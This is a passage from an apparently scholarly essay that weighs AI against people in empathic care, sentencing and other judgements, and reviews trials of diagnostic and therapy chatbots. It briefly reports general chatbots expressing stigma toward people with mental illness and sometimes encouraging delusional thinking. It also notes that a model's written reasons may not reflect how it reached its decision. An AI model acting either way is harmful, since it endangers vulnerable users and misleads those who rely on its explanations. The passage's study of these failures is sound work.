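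In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) labelled replies truthfully and let people choose whether a human or an AI wrote them. Across four studies, each with between 148 and 196 participants, people chose a human 57 to 62 percent of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic and felt more heard by them. Both results held when people wrote about events in their own lives, although the AI's lead was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The lead was about a fifth of a point when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people whom earlier raters had found highly empathic.

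In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 outsiders compared replies to other people's experiences. They rated AI as more compassionate than crisis responders. They also rated it as more compassionate than other selected human writers, even when they knew which replies were AI. These results count against the comparison with placebos, because if people still find a reply comforting when they know a machine wrote it, the comfort doesn't depend on deceiving them.

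The main evidence against a strong label effect comes from Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. They asked 641 people to rate advice on a troubled relationship, half of it written by humans and half by GPT-4, and labelled as human, labelled as AI or unlabelled. The label had no significant effect on any of their four measures, and a second experiment with 500 people also found only limited evidence of a bias against AI. Whether a human or an AI wrote the advice mattered more than the label. When correctly labelled, AI advice scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality and human advice scored 3.64.

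This conflicts with Rubin and colleagues less than it seems to. In the first experiment, average scores were lower under the AI label than under the human one on all four measures, for both kinds of advice, which is consistent with a small real effect. The experiment also had far fewer participants than the 900 it needed, because 288 people couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the advice. Participants were also judging advice for an imagined friend, and people may care more about who is sympathising when the trouble is their own.

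Touch seems to show a similar pattern. Wagner reports a finding that people rated a human's touch as more comforting than a robot's even when the physical stimulation was identical. In another experiment, a small humanoid robot touched people's shoulders during a stressful video. Their heart rates were lower, but they felt no less distressed, and up to 36 percent disliked the touch or would have preferred none.

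### What a label effect can show

These experiments show that believing a person is behind the words is part of what comforts people. Buyers of such a system who rely on ratings from people who don't know the source will therefore overestimate how much an honestly labelled machine will comfort its users. Likewise, the second of the two frightened residents may not fare quite as well once she knows that a machine is talking to her.

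The experiments can't show that care is better when it comes from someone with feelings. In the labelling studies by Rubin and colleagues, nobody felt anything for any of the participants, and those in the "human" group got their extra comfort from falsely believing that a person had responded to them. The ratings fit two interpretations. A defender of empathic AI can conclude that felt emotion contributed nothing, since the belief was enough. A critic can reply that people wanted someone to actually care about them, and that they would feel cheated on learning the truth.

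The preference for humans may also have little to do with empathy. Wenger and colleagues allow that it may be part of a general aversion to algorithms, which could fade as people get used to AI. If it did fade, that wouldn't prove that nothing was missing from the AI's care, just as a man whose wife convincingly pretends to love him may be happy but still isn't loved.

The studies are also limited because they used single messages between strangers. The participants had no past or future with the person who supposedly replied, so the studies leave out nearly everything that matters in care ethics. They can't show how much difference it makes that the carer at the bedside has known a resident for three years.

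### Sorting the tasks

The second resident's care did lack something, because nobody minded that she was afraid. How much that matters, and so whether a person is needed, depends on the task. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) similarly argues that "empathy" covers several capabilities and that which of them a system needs depends on its use. A decision-maker can ask whether the recipient would still have got what the task was for if everything else had gone well but nobody had meant any of it.

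Consolation mostly has to come from someone who can care. A widow already knows that her husband was a good man and that grief takes time. A visitor helps her by being sorry and coming to say so. The experiments fit this, since people especially discount shared feeling and concern when they come from a machine.

Keeping a dying man company is an even clearer case, because there are few later results to compare. A machine may read to him or call his daughter, and if nobody can come, a familiar voice may be better than silence. But if only the machine was there, the care home shouldn't tell the family that someone was with him.

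Parenthood is different because a parent can't hand it over even to another person. A nanny may be better than a mother at every task, but the child still needs his mother to love him. A machine can warm the bottle or help with fractions. If it also acts as if it loves him, the objection about deception applies fully, because a young child can't tell the act from real love.

The argument has little force for reminders, lifting, fetching and monitoring. A resident who needs to get from her bed to her chair has what she needs once she is safely there. Some carers value lifting by hand, and a carer may notice things while doing it, but those are separate reasons for keeping a person involved. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, compares a good use of AI in care to a prosthesis, which extends what the carer can do without replacing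 the relationship. He contrasts companion robots sold as stand-alone partners with a robot for autistic children. A therapist scripts and supervises that robot, and the sessions always end with practice between people.

Between these groups are tasks that have a practical purpose but in which the recipient may also want somebody's concern.

| Task | Reason to want a person | Reason to accept a machine |
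| --- | --- | --- |
| Calming a frightened resident at night | She may want company, or have a reason for her fear that she can't put into words | No carer may be free for an hour |
| Taking a medical history | Some patients say more when they sense that the doctor is affected | Others say more when they don't fear judgement |
| Checking on a patient after discharge | A nurse may notice what the patient leaves out | A system can contact every patient every day |
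| Talking over personal troubles | Most people prefer a human when they can choose | Many feel more heard by an AI than by a stranger |

For these tasks, it makes sense to let the recipient choose where possible, because people's preferences differ considerably in ways the averages don't show. In two of the four studies by Wenger and colleagues, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. The choice is meaningful only if the recipient knows what the machine is and can actually get a human instead.

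A resident with dementia may not be able to choose in this way, and may forget by midnight what someone explained to her at supper. The home can still have the machine tell her that it is a machine and, if it has called a carer, that one is on the way. The home shouldn't have it say that it was worried about her.

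## Whether a judgement must be made by a person

A man awaiting sentencing mainly wants the right sentence, whereas a frightened resident may want someone to worry about her. If a machine sentences as well as the best judges, it is therefore harder to say what he loses by having it decide his case.

The meaning of "as well as" depends on the kind of decision. Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards from decisions under fuzzy ones. Betting on a horse has a clear standard because the horse either wins or doesn't, so we can judge a gambler by how often he wins, without asking for his reasons. The standard for marking essays is fuzzy. Nobody can count a professor's correct grades, so we check her work by looking at how she justifies each one. Sentencing is more like marking, so we will assume both that the machine's sentences match those the best judges would give and that its written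 reasons are as good as theirs.

According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and found them all inadequate. He proposed a right to better decisions instead, whether people or machines make them. If Huq is right, the man has no complaint, but there are four arguments that he, or someone in a similar position, might still have one.

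### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, starts from *recognition respect*, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It means giving a person's standing as a person its due weight when deciding how to treat them. Everyone has a claim to it, including a murderer at his sentencing. Susienka argues that when a decision affects someone's life deeply enough, such as a life sentence or an insurer's refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, this respect requires somebody to understand what the decision will mean for that person, endorse it as right in their case, and tell them. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view an AI system can't do it, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and isn't vulnerable in the way people are, so using one to sentence a man wrongs him even if the sentence is correct.

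This worry differs from the one about responsibility gaps because it applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Judges and doctors already have duties to particular people, and a judge who merely reads out a machine's conclusion hasn't performed her duty.

Susienka thinks the handover degrades the judge as well. She borrows the idea of "effective responsibility" from John Dewey, who thought democracies decay when people feel their contribution makes no difference. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence herself has to ask whether the law requiring it is a good one. A system that predicts what courts would do can be perfectly accurate without anyone asking that question.

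Tamez and Symons hold that a person's dignity can be violated but never diminished, whereas the dignity of the judiciary can diminish. Part of what Susienka fears when judges use software may therefore be better described as a loss of dignity for the judiciary than for the judge as a person.

One of Susienka's supporting points is weak. She says that defendants deserve a judgement about their own case rather than a report about people like them, and that probability gives us no information about an individual case. But a patient learns something about his own case when a doctor tells him that nine in ten people with his condition recover. Susienka's complaint fits a risk score calculated from a postcode and a few other facts better than it fits a language model that has read the whole file and can discuss what is unusual about the defendant. Human judges also rely on what they remember of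 earlier offenders.

A more serious difficulty is that hurried officials often don't bear this weight either. A magistrate with forty cases to hear before lunch may barely notice whom she is fining. If Susienka is right, the magistrate fails these people much as a machine would, and a right to a human decision doesn't protect them unless she also has enough time. Still, even a hurried magistrate may stop and look at a defendant if he asks her to. The weight is also a burden on whoever bears it, and the philosopher John Danaher sees it as an advantage of machines that they could spare people some tragic choices.

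Human judges are also inconsistent. AI Ethics' *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication* summarises a 2026 study by Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon that compared retired judges with language models on criminal cases. The judges' sentences varied widely, while the models' were highly consistent and closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' own sentences were. This doesn't show that the models were right, because judges as a group may be too harsh on some defendants. But a man who gets eight years when another judge would have given him five has a serious grievance, even if his judge felt the gravity of the decision.

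Susienka allows for this. She says that people who have faced bias in the courts may prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't want to stop them. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. People can therefore waive the right she defends, and strong enough reasons can outweigh it. (She cites Huq as an advocate of such a right, although he rejected a general one.) The right covers at least some decisions about liberty, health and close relationships, and she wants the public to decide exactly which. *AI in the Courtroom* draws a similar conclusion about judges from the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights.

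Under Susienka's argument, machines could still decide small matters such as parking fines. A judge could also consult a machine and adopt its conclusion as her own, though Susienka doubts that judges under pressure would often disagree with the machine.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, based their defence of human judgement on the equality of citizens rather than on accuracy. They expected one common defence, that people catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improved.

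They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to decisions of the same kind, so that judge and defendant could in principle change places. A judge who knows this can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God", and her judgement is then part of a people governing itself. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members come from the same public as the accused. They think the possibility of changing places explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that anyone invented juries for this purpose. A machine can't change places with a defendant, so they write that the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

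It is unclear how likely the reversal has to be. A judge who commits burglary can go to prison, so the roles are reversible in law, but a well-paid judge will almost certainly never stand trial for stealing baby milk. The legal possibility alone may therefore do little to make her humble, yet many human judges would fail a test that required a real chance of reversal. Juries would do better on that test, because some of their members may well have been short of money themselves.

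One could also reply that reversibility is only a means to an end. People who might one day face a harsh law have a reason not to apply it harshly. A machine has no career or class interest to protect, so it may need less restraint, and the people who write its instructions can remain subject to the law. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need reversibility to matter in itself, presumably because citizens aren't equals if they must submit to something that never has to submit to anyone. This imbalance is close to what some writers call a vulnerability gap. Someone who cares only about fair and humane sentences has no reason to accept this argument.

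A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. A rule can't be merciful. If a program takes a year off the sentence of everyone whose mother is dying, every such defendant is entitled to the reduction, and getting what you are entitled to isn't mercy. But a modern language model doesn't need a rule of this kind, and it could recommend leniency in a case nobody had foreseen. Whether that would count as mercy seems to depend on whether something that can never need mercy can show it. The appeal to mercy therefore adds less to the original argument than it first appears to. Human mercy is also uneven, since a judge may find it easier to imagine herself or her son in the place of a defendant who resembles them.

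If the argument succeeds, it rules out machines as jurors and judges in criminal trials, and probably as officials who can refuse someone a benefit they live on. It has less force when the parties choose their own judge. Two building firms in a dispute, for example, don't expect the arbitrator to be a building firm. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) argues that English law should not enforce a fully autonomous AI's ruling when firms have agreed to be bound by it, because he regards adjudication as "a human practice of responsible judgment". Even if he is right that consent doesn't entitle the firms to state enforcement, they can still follow the ruling voluntarily.

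### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) discuss weapons that select their own targets. They argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules for a machine to follow, and that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. The second argument is the one that matters here, because it applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes.

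Purves and colleagues give the example of a racist soldier who fights because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates, though he only attacks legitimate targets. Another soldier is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war, but moral considerations mean nothing to him. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, even if he behaved correctly. Purves and colleagues think a machine is like the sociopath because it can't treat anything as a reason, so deploying such machines in large numbers would be like having a policy of recruiting sociopaths.

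Suppose a judge gives a burglar three years, which is the right sentence, but does so because she dislikes his accent. He has a grievance even though a fair judge would have given him the same sentence. A machine has no bad reason, and perhaps no reason at all. That isn't always objectionable. Few drivers complain that a speed camera has no reasons, because legislators weighed them when they set the limit and the camera only has to measure speed. But judgement is needed when no rule or measurement settles the case, and if a machine decides such a case without weighing the reasons, nobody has weighed them.

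It is harder now than in 2015 to say whether AI systems weigh reasons. Current systems learn from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. They can set out considerations on both sides and change their answer when a user points out a fact they missed. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to draw moral distinctions and respond appropriately to blame, so engineers have a motive to build robots that do. Kuflik, who judges a thing by how it functions, could accept that such a robot acts for reasons, but his opponents would require more than behaviour.

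It is also hard to check a human judge's reasons. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, discusses *normative uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that can remain even when all the facts are known. Cox argues that judges who feel this uncertainty and respond to it rationally often write opinions that don't fully match how they reached the decision, even when their reasons are good. A defendant therefore can't tell from the written opinion whether the judge had the right reasons. This doesn't refute Purves and colleagues, because a judge may have the right reasons without writing them all down.

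Purves and colleagues don't want an absolute ban, even on autonomous weapons. They think their objection always counts for something, but that it could be outweighed if a machine made significantly fewer mistakes than people. The argument therefore favours the judge over an equally accurate machine, but perhaps not over a much more accurate one.

### Choices with no right answer

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, argues that many important decisions have no right answer for a machine to find. The discussion so far has assumed that they do. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a musician and an accountant. For simplicity, only artistic pleasure and financial security matter. Music offers more pleasure and accounting more security, and after careful thought neither job seems better overall.

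It is tempting to conclude that the jobs are equally good. Kozlovski uses a small improvement to show that they aren't:

1. Suppose the two jobs are exactly equal in value.
2. The accounting firm now offers another 500 dollars a year, which makes its job slightly better than it was.
3. If two things are equal and one of them improves, it becomes the better of the two. The accounting job should therefore now be better than the music job.
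4. But it isn't. Someone torn between art and security is still torn after an offer of 500 dollars.
5. So the jobs weren't equal to begin with.

A much larger change would settle the matter, such as a very well-paid job in music or an accounting job that took ten hours a week. A wide range of offers between these extremes would leave the person torn. Chang says that such options are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls a choice between them a *hard choice*.

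The example doesn't show that neither job is better. Kitchen scales may be too crude to show which of two bags of flour is heavier, even with a pinch added to one, yet one bag is heavier. Perhaps one job is better for this person and he can't tell which. In that case the jobs aren't equal, just as Kozlovski concludes, but there is a right answer, and a sufficiently good machine might find it. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, insists that parity isn't uncertainty. She says that in a hard choice something about the options themselves forbids tossing a coin, which isn't so when people are merely uncertain. This explains what follows if options are on a par, but it doesn't prove that they ever are. The case for parity is more convincing when someone has tried both lives, knows them well and still can't rank them.

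If the jobs are on a par, Kozlovski thinks the person has to commit himself to one of them. He writes that people are detectives looking for the best answer in ordinary decisions, but authors in hard choices. By committing himself to music, the person becomes someone for whom art comes before security, which gives him a new reason to choose music. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang makes the same point about love, saying that by committing to Harry you make him the best person for you to spend your life with. If you merely drift into living with him, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. A machine's prediction that you would commit to Harry, even if correct, doesn't commit you to him.

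This argument shows that the man has to make the choice himself, but it doesn't favour human judges over machines. If a careers adviser or his mother chose music for him, that wouldn't be his commitment either. Similarly, the Gift-Perfect example showed that people have a reason to choose presents themselves.

He might also decide to let an app choose. Suppose it chooses accounting and he throws himself into the job. People commit themselves wholeheartedly to careers they fell into and to spouses their parents picked, so he can leave the selection to a machine and still make the commitment himself afterwards. Kozlovski warns that people who delegate their hard choices become "marionettes", but that word fits someone who asks the app again every time he has doubts better than someone who asks once and then gets on with his life.

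Chang expects machines to make more and more choices for people, and she doesn't want to ban them from doing so. She wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and involve a person when one comes up. But many systems choose by giving each option a score. One score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another, so these systems can't represent options that are on a par. Chang says in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) that forcing a ranking on such options distorts our values. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives at once can't identify hard choices, and he questions whether putting a human in the loop solves the problem. A person can't help with a hard choice if the system never identifies it. According to Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), a robot can't settle a hard choice by making a commitment of its own either.

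### Committing to a rule in advance

Kozlovski thinks institutions also face hard choices. A health service may have to decide whether scarce treatment should go to the patients who are worst off or to those who would benefit most. Its board can debate the question, commit the service to treating the worst off first, and have a machine apply that rule to every patient. People have then made the hard choice, so Kozlovski's argument gives no reason to object to the machine.

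Cox does see a problem if the board isn't sure it chose the right rule. She argues that picking one rule and building it into a machine ignores how much is at stake if the rule is wrong, and can lead the machine to choose an option that is worse on one view and better on none. Suppose the board is 60 percent confident that the worst off should come first and 40 percent confident that the greatest benefit should, and it gives the machine only the first rule. Ann is slightly worse off than Ben, but treatment would give her one more month of life and give him twenty more years. The machine treats Ann. On the first view this is only slightly better than treating Ben, and on the second it is much worse, so a doctor who took both views seriously would probably treat Ben. If Ann and Ben were equally badly off, the first rule wouldn't decide between them, and the machine might still treat Ann even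 though the second view strongly favours Ben.

The board can reduce this risk by adding exceptions, or by having the machine refer a case to a doctor when the two rules conflict. Committing in advance works best for cases like the ones the board considered. It also lets patients find out the rule before they need it, which they can't do when a tired doctor decides at midnight.

### Values inside ordinary decisions

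Moor argued that computers should not decide or rank our basic goals and values. He was thinking of a computer that promoted the welfare of computers at the expense of people, or treated inconsistency as the mark of good reasoning. He expected us to lose little by this prohibition, because people rarely change their basic values and computers could still make a wide range of other decisions.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that computers can't be kept out of choosing values, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. Susienka gives the example of a bank that is anxious to avoid defaults, which may set its system to turn down anyone who looks risky, including many people who would have repaid. Every refusal puts the bank's safety ahead of a reliable borrower's need for a loan, even though the system seems only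 to be predicting repayment.

Moor could answer, as Kuflik does, that the computer only applies the managers' ranking, but a system that learns from thousands of old decisions may learn a ranking that nobody chose.

Hard choices create a different problem for Moor. One of his examples of a decision under fuzzy standards, where we can judge a decision-maker by the reasons it offers, is choosing a career. But if music and accounting are on a par, there are excellent reasons for both, and choosing between them means ranking art against security for the person concerned. Moor would then have to forbid computers from making an everyday decision of the kind he would let a competent one make.

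An organisation can follow a more modest version of his rule. Before it uses a system, it can find out which errors the system treats as worse than others, and people with the proper authority can decide whether that ranking is acceptable. The bank's managers may learn that their system refuses five good borrowers to avoid one bad one, and decide that five is too many.

### Which judgements need a person

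None of these arguments supports a right to a human decision in every case. How much they count depends on what is at stake for the person, whether the state is using its power over him, and whether the choice is his to make.

| Decision | Reason to have a person decide | What a machine could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentencing for a serious crime | The defendant has a claim to be judged by a fellow citizen who understands what prison will mean for him | Show the judge what similar offenders received |
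| Refusing life-saving treatment | Someone should face what the refusal means for this patient | Apply a priority rule that people chose, and refer the difficult cases |
| Refusing a disability claim | The claimant may depend on the money, and an official could one day need it too | Approve the clear cases |
| A contract dispute between two firms | Weak, unless a court has to enforce the ruling | Give a ruling, if both firms agree |
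| Choosing one's own career | Only the person whose life it is can commit to it | Report how similar people fared, or suggest a choice |
| Issuing a parking fine | None, if the rule settles the case | Issue the fine |

An office that decides disability claims doesn't have to treat approvals and refusals alike. An applicant who gets the full amount she asked for is unlikely to mind that nobody deliberated over her claim. If software approves the clear cases, officials have more time for the people they may have to refuse, and can meet some of them before deciding.

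## Testing whether the system is good enough

An office that lets software approve disability claims needs to know how often the software gets them wrong. People who want to keep a human judge on principle also need to know this, because Purves and colleagues accept that their own objection on principle could be outweighed if a machine made significantly fewer mistakes.

Moor would judge a system by its record of right and wrong decisions where standards are clear, and by its reasons as well where they are fuzzy. Adjusting insulin has a fairly clear standard, because a patient's blood sugar either settles in the right range or doesn't, so an AI that does this can be judged by its record alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes reached their best dose in a median of 15 days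 with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days with the usual adjustments by a doctor.

Care and moral judgement are at the fuzzy end. Moor also puts the decisions of judges and psychiatrists there, which Weizenbaum used as examples of work that computers should not be given. People disagree about what sentencing or therapy should achieve. The results may take years to appear and have many other causes, and nobody sees how a different decision would have turned out. For example, if a widow feels better two months after someone visits her, it is hard to know whether the visit helped.

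### When the reasons are unreliable

Moor's example of a program that could give reasons was MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for hospital patients. It had over 200 rules, and in an early evaluation, experts accepted 75 percent of its recommendations. It could explain why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. These explanations consisted of the rules it had applied, so a doctor could read them to check how it had actually reached its decision.

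A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what produced the decision. If it writes equally good reasons for right and wrong decisions, an assessor learns very little from reading them. People can also misdescribe how they reached a decision, as Cox argues about judges' written opinions. But models are so fluent that a well-written justification is now much weaker evidence of competence than it was in 1979.

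The office can still use the reasons if it tests them. Suppose the software refuses a claim and gives a six-month gap in the medical file as the reason. The office can fill the gap with an unremarkable doctor's letter and run the claim again. If the software still refuses but gives a different reason, the gap probably didn't cause the first refusal. The office can also reword the file without changing any facts and see whether the decision stays the same. After a few hundred such trials, the office has a record of how far it can trust the reasons.

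Testing is also easier because failure is often easier to define than success. Therapists disagree about how best to comfort a grieving man, but they agree that nobody should help a suicidal man plan his death. An assessor can therefore count a system's dangerous conversations even without a clear standard for good ones.

### Comparing it with the help people would get

An AI system should fairly be compared with the help people would otherwise get, which is often poor or absent. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 48 percent of Americans who need mental health care receive it. In sub-Saharan Africa there are about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, and in Kenya many patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma. An AI system that is worse than a good psychiatrist or consultant may still be better than what these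 people have now.

Almost any system looks worth buying when the alternative is nothing, so the comparison should also include the extra staff hours the same money would pay for.

The officials who decide claims need testing as well. If an office finds that its software gets 4 claims in 100 wrong, it can't tell whether that is good until experts have rechecked 100 decisions by its own officials, preferably on the same claims.

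### Diagnosis and history-taking

Medicine has the most evidence. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies that compared doctors with AI systems, and the AI did better in all of these:

| What the study measured | Patients | Doctors | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis among the first three (2025) | Actors, 159 scenarios | 76% | 90% |
| The same, with skin photographs, heart traces and documents (2026) | Actors | 68% | 80% |
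| Appropriate plan after the first visit (2026) | Actors, 100 scenarios | 72% | 95% |
| Right diagnosis in an emergency department (2026) | 311 real records, with simulated conversations | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| Exact or close diagnosis, as a second opinion in an emergency department (2026) | 76 real cases, as text | 55.3% | 67.1% |

The studies with actors tested versions of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) examined why AMIE did better than the doctors in the first study. When AMIE was given transcripts of the doctors' interviews, its diagnoses were about as accurate as when it had asked the questions itself. So AMIE and the doctors were about equally good at getting information from patients, but AMIE was better at interpreting it. A clinic could therefore let a nurse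 take the history and still get much of the benefit of using AMIE.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) followed each scenario over three visits. AMIE still led on the overall plan at the third visit, with 98 percent against 81. Its treatment recommendations were also more precise, for example in naming a drug and its dose.

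*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only studies handicap doctors and count verbal fluency as clinical competence. In many of these studies, doctors and AI both read a summary by another clinician, who had already decided what was worth mentioning. The studies therefore don't test whether the AI would have noticed those details itself. The objection is weaker against the interviews with actors, where AMIE had to gather the information itself, but the doctors in those interviews still had to use an unfamiliar text chat and couldn't see the patient.

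In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested AMIE on 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed each patient up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched. Its list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases the researchers could follow up, and its first choice was right in 55. Evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's and which were the doctors' found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

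With real patients, AMIE did about as well as the doctors. The comparison wasn't quite fair, though, because many of the doctors had read AMIE's interview before seeing the patient. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so "right" may have meant only that AMIE agreed with the clinician.

The test that matters most to patients is whether they get better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without an AI tool that checked their decisions. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations found that officers with the tool kept better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of patients seen by officers without the tool.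 After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no benefit.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* uses this trial to reply to the JAMA essay by Emanuel and his co-authors, which predicts that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors. Ranji argues that AI can do better on measurable steps, such as choosing tests, without improving patients' outcomes. The trial doesn't refute the essay, because it tested AI advising clinicians rather than AI alone, and the officers didn't follow the advice in 23 percent of the reviewed high-risk alerts. But Ranji is right that a higher diagnostic score doesn't show that patients benefit. Two of the essay's four authors also have a commercial interest. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

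Testing a system on its own may also fail to show how well members of the public will do when they use it for advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and did worse than people who didn't use them.

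The chatbots also did well on relevant questions from medical exams, so anyone who chose one by its exam results would have been misled. Moor warned against this kind of mistake with the example of a company that announces its computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, when the computer had only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority. The three models, including GPT-4o, are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better, but a buyer can find that out only by watching ordinary people use them.

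### Therapy chatbots

Standards are less clear for therapy than for diagnosis, and the two best-known studies of 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a test of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The researchers gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and compared them with 104 similar people who had no access to it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. Users reported about as much trust and collaboration with Therabot as patients usually do with a human therapist.

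Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, so the control group matters. The researchers compare the results with those of good outpatient therapy, but the trial didn't provide anyone with a therapist. However, almost three-quarters of the Therabot users were having no other treatment, so for them a comparison with no treatment was realistic.

Moore and colleagues concluded that language models should not replace therapists. They drew 17 features of good care from ten documents that guide therapists in the United States and Britain, including not stigmatising clients and not going along with delusions. They then tested whether models such as GPT-4o showed stigma, and how those models responded to signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and mania. The models, including larger and newer ones, expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged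 delusional thinking.

These results are compatible because the studies looked at different people and different systems. Moore and colleagues point out that the Therabot trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and that clinicians checked all of Therabot's messages. Their own study tested general models, without such checks, on the kinds of problem the trial had screened out. A chatbot may well help most people with moderate depression and still be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. Heinz himself says that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

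Moore and colleagues tested models from April 2025 or earlier. Their findings are therefore a reason to run the same tests on any system a clinic is considering, but they don't prove that it would fail.

In newer trials, the size of the effect depends heavily on what is being compared. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, studied 263 adults on a nine-week online course. The course had a large effect compared with a waiting list, at 1.23 standard deviations, but the difference between AI and human weekly feedback was only 0.10. Participants' beliefs about who wrote the feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms either, so the label effects in the empathy experiments may matter less in treatment.

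The trial by Hlynsson and colleagues was too small to show that AI feedback is as good as human feedback. They had decided in advance to tolerate a difference of 3.32 points on a 68-point anxiety scale. The trial stopped early, with little more than half the planned participants, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 3.62 points in one direction to 5.91 in the other, so a larger difference than they would tolerate remains possible. A psychologist also read every AI message before sending it, though she never changed one.

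*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026), a trial with distressed university students, reports improvements in anxiety, depression and well-being. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), students who used the AI had less anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy. But in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the researchers say the AI is probably best used as an early intervention or alongside other care.

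Two studies found little evidence that specialised chatbots improve how people feel more than general ones do. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with no treatment in 185 adults, and found no significant differences in depression or anxiety. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared a chatbot for practising mindfulness with a general chatbot and a web page. Students kept using the specialised chatbot more regularly, but differences in how they felt were less apparent. The study had only 45 students, so it could have missed a real benefit.

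### Following up, noticing and disagreeing

AI systems now have some social competence. In the study by Tu and colleagues, specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy and communication. But a system can be polite and sympathetic and still lack other social skills that carers and judges need.

One is asking follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their conversations and found that in 16, the user began by giving only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. A good doctor would ask much more consistently. AMIE, which tracks what information is still missing, drew out about as much as doctors did. The general chatbots' failure to follow up may therefore have been due more to their design than to the limits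 of language models.

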